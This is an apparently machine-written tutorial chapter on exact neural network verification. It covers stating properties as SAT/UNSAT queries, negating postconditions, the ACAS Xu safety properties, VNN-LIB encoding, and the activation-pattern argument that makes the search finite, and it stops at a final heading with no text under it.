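# Formulating exact neural network verification as a decision problem

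## Networks, properties and the question a verifier answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained neural network does on every input in some set, including untested ones. Exact verification states a claim about this behavior as a yes-or-no question about the network's arithmetic, with no approximation in the question itself. A program called a verifier then tries to answer it.

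A verifier checks specific properties of a network rather than its overall correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. But people can write down partial requirements, such as that a slightly brighter photograph of the same cat should get the same label, or that a controller's output should stay under a limit whenever its sensor readings fall in a stated range.

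### A network with its weights fixed

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and hands another list to the next. A layer works in two steps. It first applies an affine map, z = Ax + b: every entry of z is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers plus a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to each entry. The activation that matters most here is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

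ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The second step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, stacking layers would add little, because applying one affine map after another gives another affine map, so all of the network's nonlinearity comes from its ReLUs.

Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) define a ReLU network as a sequence of layers, each with a matrix A and a vector b of rational numbers and an activation that is either the ReLU or the identity, which leaves values unchanged. Each layer outputs as many numbers as the next takes as input, and the network computes the composition of its layers. The identity appears mostly in the last layer, where the designer wants raw scores that may be negative. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, also fit the definition because they are affine maps in which many weights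 are zero and others repeat.

Training sets the entries of A and b, and verification starts after training ends. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, does not consider learning and takes every weight and bias as given. With the weights fixed, a weight times an input is a constant times an unknown, which is linear. If the weights were also unknown, the product would multiply two unknowns, making the problem much harder.

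A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

In matrix terms the first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the biases −1 and 0. The second has the single row (1, 1), no bias, and the identity as its activation. The property of interest is that y never exceeds 1.2. Running the network at three points gives:

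| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### What testing leaves open

All three outputs are below 1.2, but the square contains infinitely many other inputs. More tests could refute a claim about all of them by finding one bad output, but could not prove it, however many were run.

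Random sampling can miss a violation even when one exists. Suppose the property had been y ≤ 0.99. It is false, since the point (1, 0.5) gives 1, but nearly all the violating inputs lie in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, which takes up about half of one percent of the square. A hundred points drawn uniformly at random miss all the violating inputs about 60% of the time. With two inputs, the tester can draw more points. But a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, has 784 pixels, and trying only two brightness values for each pixel would take 2^784 runs, a number with 237 digits. Pulina and Tacchella observed in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) that exhaustive testing is hopeless and sampling offers a probabilistic guarantee at best.

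Samples can also mislead when they miss the region where a network fails. Bollig gives a network with three ReLUs that outputs 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93), so it seems to approximately compute the larger of its two inputs. At (−10, −10), however, all three ReLUs give zero, and the network outputs its final bias, 0.07, instead of a value near −10.

Some tools still answer from samples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an entrant named SobolBox, which samples inputs, adjusts the most promising ones to find the highest and lowest outputs it can, and reports that no violation exists if the resulting range contains none. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". The true range may be wider than the one found, so the search may have missed a violation.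 The competition also includes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in which some networks have violations that are hard to find with standard attack methods.

Samples can prove a claim about every input only when combined with some fact about how the function behaves between them. In the running example, that fact is convexity. The output y is a sum of ReLUs of affine functions with positive weights, so it is convex, and a convex function on a square takes its largest value at a corner. At the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), y is 0, 1, 0 and 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the property y ≤ 1.2 holds. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights across several layers and rarely have such convenient structure, so verifiers need a method that does not depend on it.

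### Preconditions, postconditions and queries

Albarghouthi puts properties in a common form: for any input x that satisfies a precondition, the network produces an output that satisfies a postcondition. The inputs that satisfy the precondition make up the input region. In the running example, the precondition is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is y ≤ 1.2. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output violates the postcondition.

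To check that the output satisfies the postcondition for every input in the region, a verifier searches for a counterexample. The query is whether some input in the region produces an output that violates the postcondition. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, in which case the property holds.

The terms SAT and UNSAT come from logic, where a formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. Here the formula describes a failure, so SAT means that the property does not hold, which can confuse newcomers who expect SAT to be the good result. The competition that Ladner and colleagues report follows the same convention. Each specification file defines what would count as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

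The two answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A SAT answer can come with its counterexample, which anyone with a copy of the network can check by running the network on that input. An UNSAT answer is about the whole region, so there is no single input that confirms it, and its users rely on the verifier's reasoning.

Most properties that people verify fall into a few informal categories. One is robustness, which means that a small change to an input cannot change the network's decision. Albarghouthi takes an image c with pixel values from 0 to 1 and allows every pixel to change by at most 0.1. The verifier checks whether any image in that region gets a different label from c.

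A safety question is whether the network can do something its designers have ruled out. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used as the test case in *Reluplex*. Its networks score the possible steering advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for carrying on as before to stay below 1,500 whenever an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The query is whether any such situation produces a higher score.

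A reachability question asks whether the output can land in a given set, which need not be a bad one. In the running example, "Can y exceed 0.9?" is a reachability question, and its answer is SAT, with (1, 0.5) as the witness. Some tools compute the whole set of outputs that an input region can produce, then check whether it overlaps the given set.

### The decision problem

These questions differ in where the sets come from and in what people do with the answer. Formally they are the same problem:

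Given a network N with n inputs and m outputs, a set X of possible inputs and a set B of forbidden outputs, is there an x in X such that N(x) is in B?

This is a decision problem, meaning that every instance has a yes-or-no answer. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) states it in almost the same way and adds the usual restriction that linear constraints describe both X and B. The set B contains exactly the outputs that break the postcondition. The network is part of the problem's input, along with X and B, so a method that solves the problem has to work for every network of the class.

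Ehlers frames the problem slightly differently, as finding input and output values that satisfy a set of linear constraints and match what the network computes, or concluding that none exist. In this version, a single constraint can involve both inputs and outputs, such as "the output is larger than the first input". It is also closer to what a solver receives, which is a list of constraints over named unknowns.

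For the running example, X is the unit square and B is the set of numbers above 1.2. To write the query out, give a name to the value that goes into each ReLU as well as to the value that comes out. Katz and colleagues use such a pair of variables for every ReLU, one facing back to the previous layer and one facing forward to the next. With z1 and z2 for the values going in, the full query is:

```
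0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2 − 1
z2 = x1 − x2
h1 = ReLU(z1)
h2 = ReLU(z2)
y  = h1 + h2
y  > 1.2
```

The verifier must find values for x1, x2, z1, z2, h1, h2 and y that make every line true at once, or prove that none exist. The first two lines are the precondition, the next five encode the network, and the last is the violation of the postcondition.

The values of the original two unknowns, x1 and x2, determine the five added ones through the equations and the ReLU constraints. An assignment to all seven therefore satisfies the five middle lines exactly when it consists of the values from one run of the network.

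A counterexample must satisfy every line. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, then z1, z2, h1 and h2 all equal 0.5 and y = 1, which satisfies every line except the last. Raising h2 to 0.8 makes the output 1.3, which satisfies the last line but violates h2 = ReLU(z2), because the ReLU of 0.5 is 0.5. The network cannot produce these values, so they are not a counterexample.

Everything in the list except the two ReLU constraints is a linear equation or inequality. Long-established methods solve systems of these quickly, so the difficulty of the query comes from the ReLU constraints. Each one is a choice between two linear cases, which leaves finitely many combinations of cases to search, even though the square contains infinitely many points.

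### Where the formulation came from

The idea of giving a network to a constraint solver goes back to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, who believed theirs was the first formal verification of a machine-learning technique of this kind. Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. Its activation was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that solvers could not handle exactly because it uses the exponential function. They therefore covered the curve with small boxes, which they encoded as linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". A proof about the boxes also held for the network, but a violation might exist only in the boxes. When that happened, their program made the boxes smaller and tried again. It found real violations of the range they wanted, 0.35 metres either side of the centre, and proved a range of 0.575 metres. A ReLU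 needs no boxes because each of its two pieces is already linear, and in 2017 two papers used this to pose the question exactly. Katz and colleagues added the ReLU as a basic relation to the logic of linear constraints over the real numbers and wrote a solver for the combination. Each of their 45 ACAS Xu networks had 300 ReLUs, while the dedicated tools they compared their work with had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Ehlers stated the problem described above and also covered max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs.

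The ACAS Xu networks were still among the benchmarks in 2026, alongside networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, predict operating points for power grids, classify images and malware, or act as controllers. The main track of the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,182 with the answer SAT and 1,982 with UNSAT.

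## Turning a desired property into a search for a violation

People usually state a property as a claim about every input in a region, but a verifier searches for a counterexample, so somebody has to translate the claim into a query. Mistakes in the translation are easy to miss because the verifier still returns SAT or UNSAT when the query is wrong.

### Negating the claim

Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and N for the network. The property is:

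for all x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))

This claim is false exactly when some x satisfies the "if" part and fails the "then" part. The query is therefore the one that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*:

is there an x such that P(x) and not Q(N(x))?

The "not" applies only to the postcondition. The precondition carries over unchanged, because a counterexample has to lie inside the input region. Three rules then push the "not" inward until it disappears into the comparisons:

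- not (A and B) becomes (not A) or (not B)
- not (A or B) becomes (not A) and (not B)
- not (a ≤ b) becomes a > b, and not (a < b) becomes a ≥ b

The first two rules, known as De Morgan's laws, swap "and" with "or", which affects how a verifier can search. If a violation means "A or B", the verifier can search separately for an input that satisfies A and one that satisfies B, and the answer is SAT if either search succeeds. If a violation means "A and B", separate searches are not enough, because the same input must satisfy both. In the running example, the corner (1, 1) gives h1 = 1 and the corner (1, 0) gives h2 = 1, but no input gives both, since y would then be 2 and y never exceeds 1.

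### Robustness of a ten-class classifier

Take a network that reads handwritten digits and an image c that it correctly labels 7. It outputs ten scores, y0 to y9, and the highest score wins. As in the earlier robustness example, every pixel may change by at most 0.1. The postcondition is that 7 keeps the highest score, which takes nine inequalities:

y7 > y0 and y7 > y1 and … and y7 > y9

Its negation has nine alternatives:

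y0 ≥ y7 or y1 ≥ y7 or … or y9 ≥ y7

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe requires robustness specifications in this form. The number of alternatives grows with the number of classes, so the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with 100 classes, needs 99.

A user can also run nine separate queries, each with the same input region and one alternative, such as y3 ≥ y7. The property holds if all nine return UNSAT and fails as soon as one returns SAT, so the nine queries give the same answer as the single query whenever every run finishes. Each of the nine contains the whole network, so a verifier that starts afresh each time repeats its work on the hidden layers. But if eight queries return UNSAT and the ninth runs out of time, the user knows that only one digit could still displace the 7, whereas a single query that runs out of time gives no such partial result.

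According to the documentation of Vehicle, a language for writing specifications, verifiers' query formats often lack "or", so one property may have to be split into many queries. Vehicle generates these queries automatically.

Mistakenly joining the nine alternatives with "and" instead of "or" makes the solver search for an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 7. This mistake is dangerous because a user could take UNSAT as a proof of robustness, when it proves only that 7 never comes last.

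Robustness can also be defined on the scores themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues require N(x) to be within δ of N(c) whenever x is within ε of c. If distance means the largest change in any single score, the postcondition for ten scores is twenty inequalities joined by "and", an upper and a lower limit for each score. The query then has twenty alternatives, one for each inequality that could be violated. N(c) adds no difficulty, because c is fixed and the user can compute N(c) beforehand.

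### The ACAS Xu properties

Safety properties come in more varied logical shapes, and the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show most of them. Each network takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, in radians, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
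- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second

Each network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (COC), which means the aircraft can keep its course, and one each for weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR) turns. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers conventionally select the class with the highest. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

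The table gives six of the properties, with the violation that a verifier has to look for.

| Property | Input region | Desired output | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC is at most 1,500 | COC > 1,500 |
| φ2 | as for φ1 | COC is not the highest score | COC ≥ WL and COC ≥ WR and COC ≥ SL and COC ≥ SR |
| φ3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC is not the lowest score | COC ≤ WL and COC ≤ WR and COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR |
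| φ5 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | SR is the lowest score | SR > COC or SR > WL or SR > WR or SR > SL |
| φ7 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; θ and ψ from −3.141592 to 3.141592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | neither SL nor SR is the lowest score | SL is lowest, or SR is lowest |
| φ8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −2.356194; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | WL or COC is the lowest score | some score is below WL, and some score is below COC |

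Property φ2 requires that, when the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" (COC) never has the highest score, which would make it the worst advice. At least one of the other four scores must therefore be higher, so the postcondition is four inequalities joined by "or". Negation reverses each inequality and turns the "or" into "and", so a counterexample must give COC a score at least as high as each of the other four.

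Property φ5 requires the network to advise a strong right turn (SR) when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. SR's score must be lower than each of the other four, so the postcondition joins four inequalities with "and", and the violation joins their negations with "or". A counterexample needs only one advisory with a lower score than SR. In general, the query contains an "or" when the property requires a particular advisory, as it does for robustness, but not when the property forbids one.

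Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict". The answer was SAT for 35 of them and UNSAT for one. They later judged the violations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The SAT answers were correct, but φ2 was too strict a requirement. They tested φ5 on a single network, and the answer was UNSAT.

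The violations of φ7 and φ8 mix "and" with "or". φ7 is violated if SL is lowest or SR is lowest. Each of these conditions is four inequalities joined by "and", so φ7 gives two alternatives of four inequalities each. φ8 is violated if at least one of four scores is below WL and at least one of four is below COC, so its violation is two "or" conditions joined by "and". Ladner and colleagues report that competition specifications are alternatives joined by "or", each a list of constraints joined by "and". Expanding φ8 into this form gives 4 × 4 = 16 alternatives.

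For φ8, we can reduce them to three. If neither WL nor COC has the lowest score, then WR, SL or SR does, so the violation is that at least one of these three scores is below both WL and COC. Applying De Morgan's laws automatically would not produce this shorter form, because it depends on the scores being ordered numbers. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to φ8. Their solver ran out of time on φ7, whose input region is far larger than that of φ5.

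A precondition can also contain "or". Property φ6 concerns an intruder that is far away and not straight ahead, with θ either between 0.7 and 3.141592 or between −3.141592 and −0.7. The query keeps this "or" because the precondition carries over unchanged. The property requires COC to be the selected advisory, which can be violated in four ways, so a verifier that accepts only "and" would need 2 × 4 = 8 queries.

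### Reachability and the reduction to one output

A reachability question needs no negation, because it already describes the outputs to look for. For "Can y exceed 0.9?", the last line of the running query is y > 0.9. An output set with several parts becomes a list of alternatives, such as "y is between 0 and 0.25, or between 0.5 and 0.75".

Simple reachability questions can also express all the properties above. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) reduces verification to the question of whether the single output of a network can be at least zero. The theorem covers every quantifier-free linear condition on the outputs, which means any combination of linear comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". Given a condition that describes the violation, the reduction adds neurons to the original network so that the new network's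 single output is at least zero exactly when the condition holds. The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the condition.

The construction follows the structure of the formula:

- **A comparison**, rearranged as c1·y1 + … + ck·yk + d ≥ 0, needs one neuron that computes the left-hand side.
- **"A and B"** uses the neurons a and b already built for A and B, each at least zero exactly when its condition holds. The new output is −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b). It is zero if a and b are both at least zero, and negative otherwise.
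- **"Not A"** needs an extra input ε, greater than 0 and at most 1. The new output is −ε − a. If a is negative, some small enough ε makes this at least zero. If a is zero or positive, no ε does.

For φ2 the result is

−ReLU(WL − COC) − ReLU(WR − COC) − ReLU(SL − COC) − ReLU(SR − COC)

which is zero when no other score exceeds COC and negative otherwise.

Isac and colleagues build "A or B" from these pieces as "not (not A and not B)", but this can give the wrong result. Suppose a = b = −0.25, so that A and B are both false. With ε = 0.5, the output for "A or B" is −0.5 + ReLU(0.25) + ReLU(0.25) = 0, which counts as true. This happens because the search can choose ε, and a large ε interferes with the inner negations. The construction can be fixed by first pushing every "not" down to the comparisons, as above, and then using max(a, b) for "or", since the larger of two numbers is at least zero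 exactly when at least one of them is. The theorem then holds, and the number of added neurons still grows only in proportion to the size of the condition.

Maxima are also how Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) handle "or" in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They start from the desired property instead of its violation. For a property of the form c·y ≥ b, they append a linear layer that computes c·y − b. For properties joined by "or" they append a layer that takes the maximum of these values, and for properties joined by "and" one that takes the minimum, which is a maximum with the signs reversed. The final output is at least zero where the property holds and negative where it fails. For the digit classifier it is

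min(y7 − y0, y7 − y1, …, y7 − y9)

which is the margin by which 7 beats its closest rival. The lowest value of this output over the region then shows how nearly the property fails, if a tool minimises it rather than only testing its sign.

The appended layers keep the network piecewise-linear. Bunel and colleagues write the larger of two numbers as

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l) + l

where l is any number that q cannot fall below. The second ReLU never has a negative input, so only the first presents a real choice between two cases. Finding the smallest of nine differences takes eight pairwise comparisons, which adds eight such choices to the network. Nine separate queries would each repeat the choices in the original network instead. For nested conditions the saving is larger, because multiplying out "and" and "or" can make the number of alternatives grow exponentially. Bunel and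 colleagues do not expect the new form to be easier to solve. Its advantage, in their view, is that a single procedure can then prove properties with several "or" clauses, where earlier work had split them into separate queries.

A single output also simplifies the design of verification methods. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every violation has the form y > c, so a network can be replaced with a smaller one whose output is never lower. In one example, the original network computes 34x for positive inputs, and merging its two hidden neurons gives a network that computes 70x. For x between 20 and 21, the merged network's output is at most 1,470, which proves that the original also satisfies y ≤ 1,500. With several outputs and a mixture of inequalities, no single direction of error would be safe for all of them.

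Benchmark designers also build part of a property into the network when the specification language cannot express it. In the LinearizeNN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the network's output has to stay close to a linear function of its input, so the property involves both inputs and outputs. The designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. The specification then needs only limits on outputs.

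### Ties and strict inequalities

Negation turns "at most" into "more than", so a property with a non-strict inequality gives a query with a strict one. In the running example, the property y ≤ 1 holds, so the correct query, whose last line is y > 1, is UNSAT.

Some solvers accept only =, ≤ and ≥. The closest query they can express ends with y ≥ 1, and it is SAT. For example, x = (1, 0) gives h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and y = 1. In fact, y = 1 along the whole edge x1 = 1, because h1 = x2 and h2 = 1 − x2 add up to 1 there. The solver can therefore return any of infinitely many points, none of which violates the property.

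Replacing > with ≥ enlarges the set of forbidden outputs. UNSAT still proves the original property, but SAT may mean only that there is a tie. Running the network on the returned point reveals the tie, but a real violation might still exist elsewhere. The user could instead search for y ≥ 1.001. Any point found would be a real counterexample, but UNSAT would not rule out values of y between 1 and 1.001.

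Some methods handle strict inequalities exactly. Isac and colleagues use an extra input ε to replace y > 1 with y ≥ 1 + ε for some positive ε, so nobody has to choose its value in advance. A solver can also support strict inequalities directly. Katz and colleagues present their algorithm using only =, ≤ and ≥ for simplicity, but note that extended versions of the simplex method, the standard algorithm on which theirs builds, can handle strict inequalities.

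Bunel and colleagues' constraints treat an output of zero or less as a counterexample, although a property of the form c·y ≥ b still holds when the appended output is exactly zero. On 500 collision-detection problems, versions of their method that only searched for a solution stopped as soon as they found a value of zero. Some of these solutions were not valid counterexamples, because large constants in the encoding had introduced numerical errors. Only the version that went on to minimise the output was correct on every problem.

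Even without such errors, the person who writes the property has to decide what a tie means. If 7 and 1 receive the same score, the postcondition y7 > y1 counts the tie as a failure, while y7 ≥ y1, the form that Bunel and colleagues use, counts it as a success. The deployed program has its own rule, often to pick the first of the tied classes. To match that rule, the specification would need y7 > yj for the digits before 7 and y7 ≥ yj for those after it. The ACAS Xu descriptions are also ambiguous about ties. For example, "The score for COC is not the minimal score" leaves open whether a score tied for lowest is minimal. The table above treats a tied COC as minimal, so a tie violates φ3. Under the same reading, a tied SR satisfies φ5.

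Ties have also affected competition results. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, which could turn an UNSAT instance into a SAT one. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a search for y > 1 in the running example becomes a search for y > 0.9999, which succeeds. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfied its constraints only within 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count against tools that had returned UNSAT. Under that rule, a tool that returned (1, 0) and one that returned UNSAT would both have scored.

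### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a language based on the notation that general logic solvers use. The network comes in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, after a line that gives the version number, the running query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

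(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.2))
```

The operator comes before its operands, and indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The word `real` allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers. The first four assertions give the input region. The last assertion describes the violation, so the property y ≤ 1.2 does not appear in the file. A user who forgot to negate the property and wrote `(<= Y[0] 1.2)` would get SAT from almost any verifier, with an ordinary input such as (0, 0) as the supposed counterexample.

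All the assertions must hold together, as if "and" joined them. Alternatives therefore have to go inside a single assertion. For the digit classifier, with the middle lines left out, it is:

```
(assert (or (>= Y[0] Y[7])
            (>= Y[1] Y[7])
            ...
            (>= Y[9] Y[7])))
```

Nine separate assertions would produce the mistaken query in which 7 has to lose to every other digit at once.

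VNN-LIB has `and`, `or` and six comparisons (<, <=, >, >=, == and !=), but no "not" and no "for all". Omitting "not" doesn't limit what the language can express, because the negation of each comparison is another of the six, but the person or program that writes the file has to do the negation. Cordeiro and colleagues listed this as a weakness of version 1.0, along with the length of its files. Stating robustness for an image network with 792 inputs takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

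*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes that earlier version, which relied on a naming convention in which variables beginning with X were inputs and those beginning with Y were outputs. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the earlier version had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants of the language. It also had no way to state which kind of numbers a query was about, and no formal semantics, meaning a rule that assigns each file one precise mathematical question. Without such a rule, nobody could prove that a verifier answered the question in the file, or that a program that simplified queries preserved their meaning.

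Daggitt (2025) announced the new standard in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query in steps. An assignment gives a value to every declared input. The network then determines the value of every declared output. With these values in place, each comparison is true or false, and `and` and `or` combine the results in the usual way. The whole query means:

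there exists an input assignment under which every assertion is true

In this definition, only the inputs are unknowns. The network computes the outputs from them, and hidden values appear only if the user declares them. The constraint list for the running example also treated the hidden values and the output as unknowns, but both formulations give the same answer.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the definition in Agda, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to rule out inconsistencies in the standard. The same definition covers queries that declare several networks.

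The meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on what the network file computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out, for example, that its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence without a mathematical formula. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a model format has to supply, including its number types, its arithmetic and the function that each model represents, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A query has an exact meaning once someone has supplied these things for a particular version of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 is writing a semantics for part of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date by 2026.

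Tools have begun to adopt version 2.0. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most of the 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. One entrant, Agate, used a parser that did not yet support strict inequalities.

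## Activation patterns and why the search is finite

Each ReLU constraint in a query is a choice between two linear cases. In full, h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

These two cases are the phases of the ReLU. The ReLU is active in the first case and inactive in the second.

Both cases allow z = 0, but this overlap does not change what the network computes, because h is 0 either way. Ehlers lets a ReLU with z = 0 be in either phase. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues make the active case strict, z > 0, so that exactly one case applies. The non-strict version suits solvers that accept only =, ≤ and ≥.

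The overlap does matter for counting, because an input with z = 0 fits more than one combination of phases. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) call the phase at zero "arbitrary but irrelevant" to the output, but when they count combinations, they treat a ReLU as active only if its output is above zero.

### Fixing every phase

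An activation pattern is a choice of phase for every ReLU in the network. Once a pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a single affine function, which can be computed by substituting each layer into the next, starting from the first.

The values entering the first layer's ReLUs are A1x + b1, which is affine in the input x. Active ReLUs keep their entries and inactive ones replace them with zero. This has the same effect as multiplying by a matrix D1 that has a 1 on its diagonal for each active ReLU, a 0 for each inactive one, and zeros elsewhere. The result is still affine in x, and so is whatever the next layer computes from it. For two hidden layers the output is

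N(x) = A3 D2 (A2 D1 (A1x + b1) + b2) + b3

This formula holds only for inputs that produce the chosen pattern. For those inputs, every active ReLU receives z ≥ 0 and every inactive one receives z ≤ 0. With the pattern fixed, each z is an affine function of x, so each condition is a linear inequality in x.

The formulas for later layers assume that the earlier phases are right. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) resolve this possible circularity by induction in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's formulas hold for every input, so its inequalities are true exactly when its phases are right. When those phases are right, the second layer's formulas are also right, and the argument repeats for each layer.

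Their example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three ReLUs, with no biases. Take the pattern in which the first two ReLUs of each layer are active and the third is inactive:

- The first layer receives x1, x2 and −x2. The pattern requires x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, and the layer outputs x1, x2 and 0.
- The second layer receives x2 − x1, x2 and 0. The pattern requires x2 ≥ x1, and the layer outputs x2 − x1, x2 and 0.
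- The final layer adds the first and third of these values and subtracts the second, which gives −x1.

So the network computes −x1 wherever x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ x1. The last ReLU receives 0 throughout this region, so calling it active would give the same region and output.

The inequalities for a pattern, together with those for a bounded input region, describe a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure to define a piecewise-linear network as one that is linear on each of the polyhedra that make up its input region.

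For a single activation pattern, every constraint in the query is linear. Checking whether some input satisfies all of them is therefore a linear program, the problem of satisfying linear inequalities over the real numbers or optimising a linear function subject to them. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

### The basic procedure

For a network with N ReLUs, the following procedure answers any query whose precondition and violation are lists of linear constraints joined by "and":

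1. List all 2^N activation patterns.
2. For each pattern, write a linear program with the precondition, the affine equations of the layers, the two linear constraints that each ReLU's phase imposes, and the violation.
3. If a linear program has a solution, return SAT with the input values from that solution.
4. If none of them has a solution, return UNSAT.

If the violation is a list of alternatives joined by "or", the procedure solves one linear program for each combination of pattern and alternative. For a strict inequality such as y > 1.2, the solver can maximise y and check whether the maximum exceeds 1.2.

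The procedure always terminates, because there are finitely many linear programs and a solver settles each one in finitely many steps.

A SAT answer is correct because the solution satisfies one of the two cases for every ReLU, and each case implies h = ReLU(z). The solution's values are therefore the ones the network computes on an input that satisfies the precondition and produces a forbidden output.

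An UNSAT answer is also correct. If a counterexample existed, running the network on it would give one of the 2^N patterns, with each ReLU active if it receives z ≥ 0 and inactive otherwise. The values from the run would satisfy that pattern's linear program, so the procedure would have found a solution and returned SAT.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also state that the query is satisfiable if and only if at least one of the linear sub-problems is. Wu and colleagues give a more general version, in which a solver may divide the query in any way, as long as the parts together cover all of it and the method used on each part always answers correctly.

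The proof depends on three properties of the problem:

- **Finitely many pieces.** Two phases per ReLU give 2^N patterns, and an activation function with p linear pieces would give p^N. A max-pooling node has one phase for each of its inputs. The sigmoid has no linear pieces, so no finite list of patterns describes it exactly.
- **Linear constraints.** If the precondition limited the straight-line distance from an image, the sub-problems would contain squares and would no longer be linear programs.
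- **Rational weights.** A computer can store fractions and then add, multiply and compare them without error. If the weights were arbitrary real numbers, a program might have only approximations of them, and no finite number of digits would show that a maximum of exactly 1.2 does not exceed 1.2. Weights that a computer stores in floating point are all rational.

The proof does not require the input region to be bounded, and it works for any number of layers.

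### The running example in four linear programs

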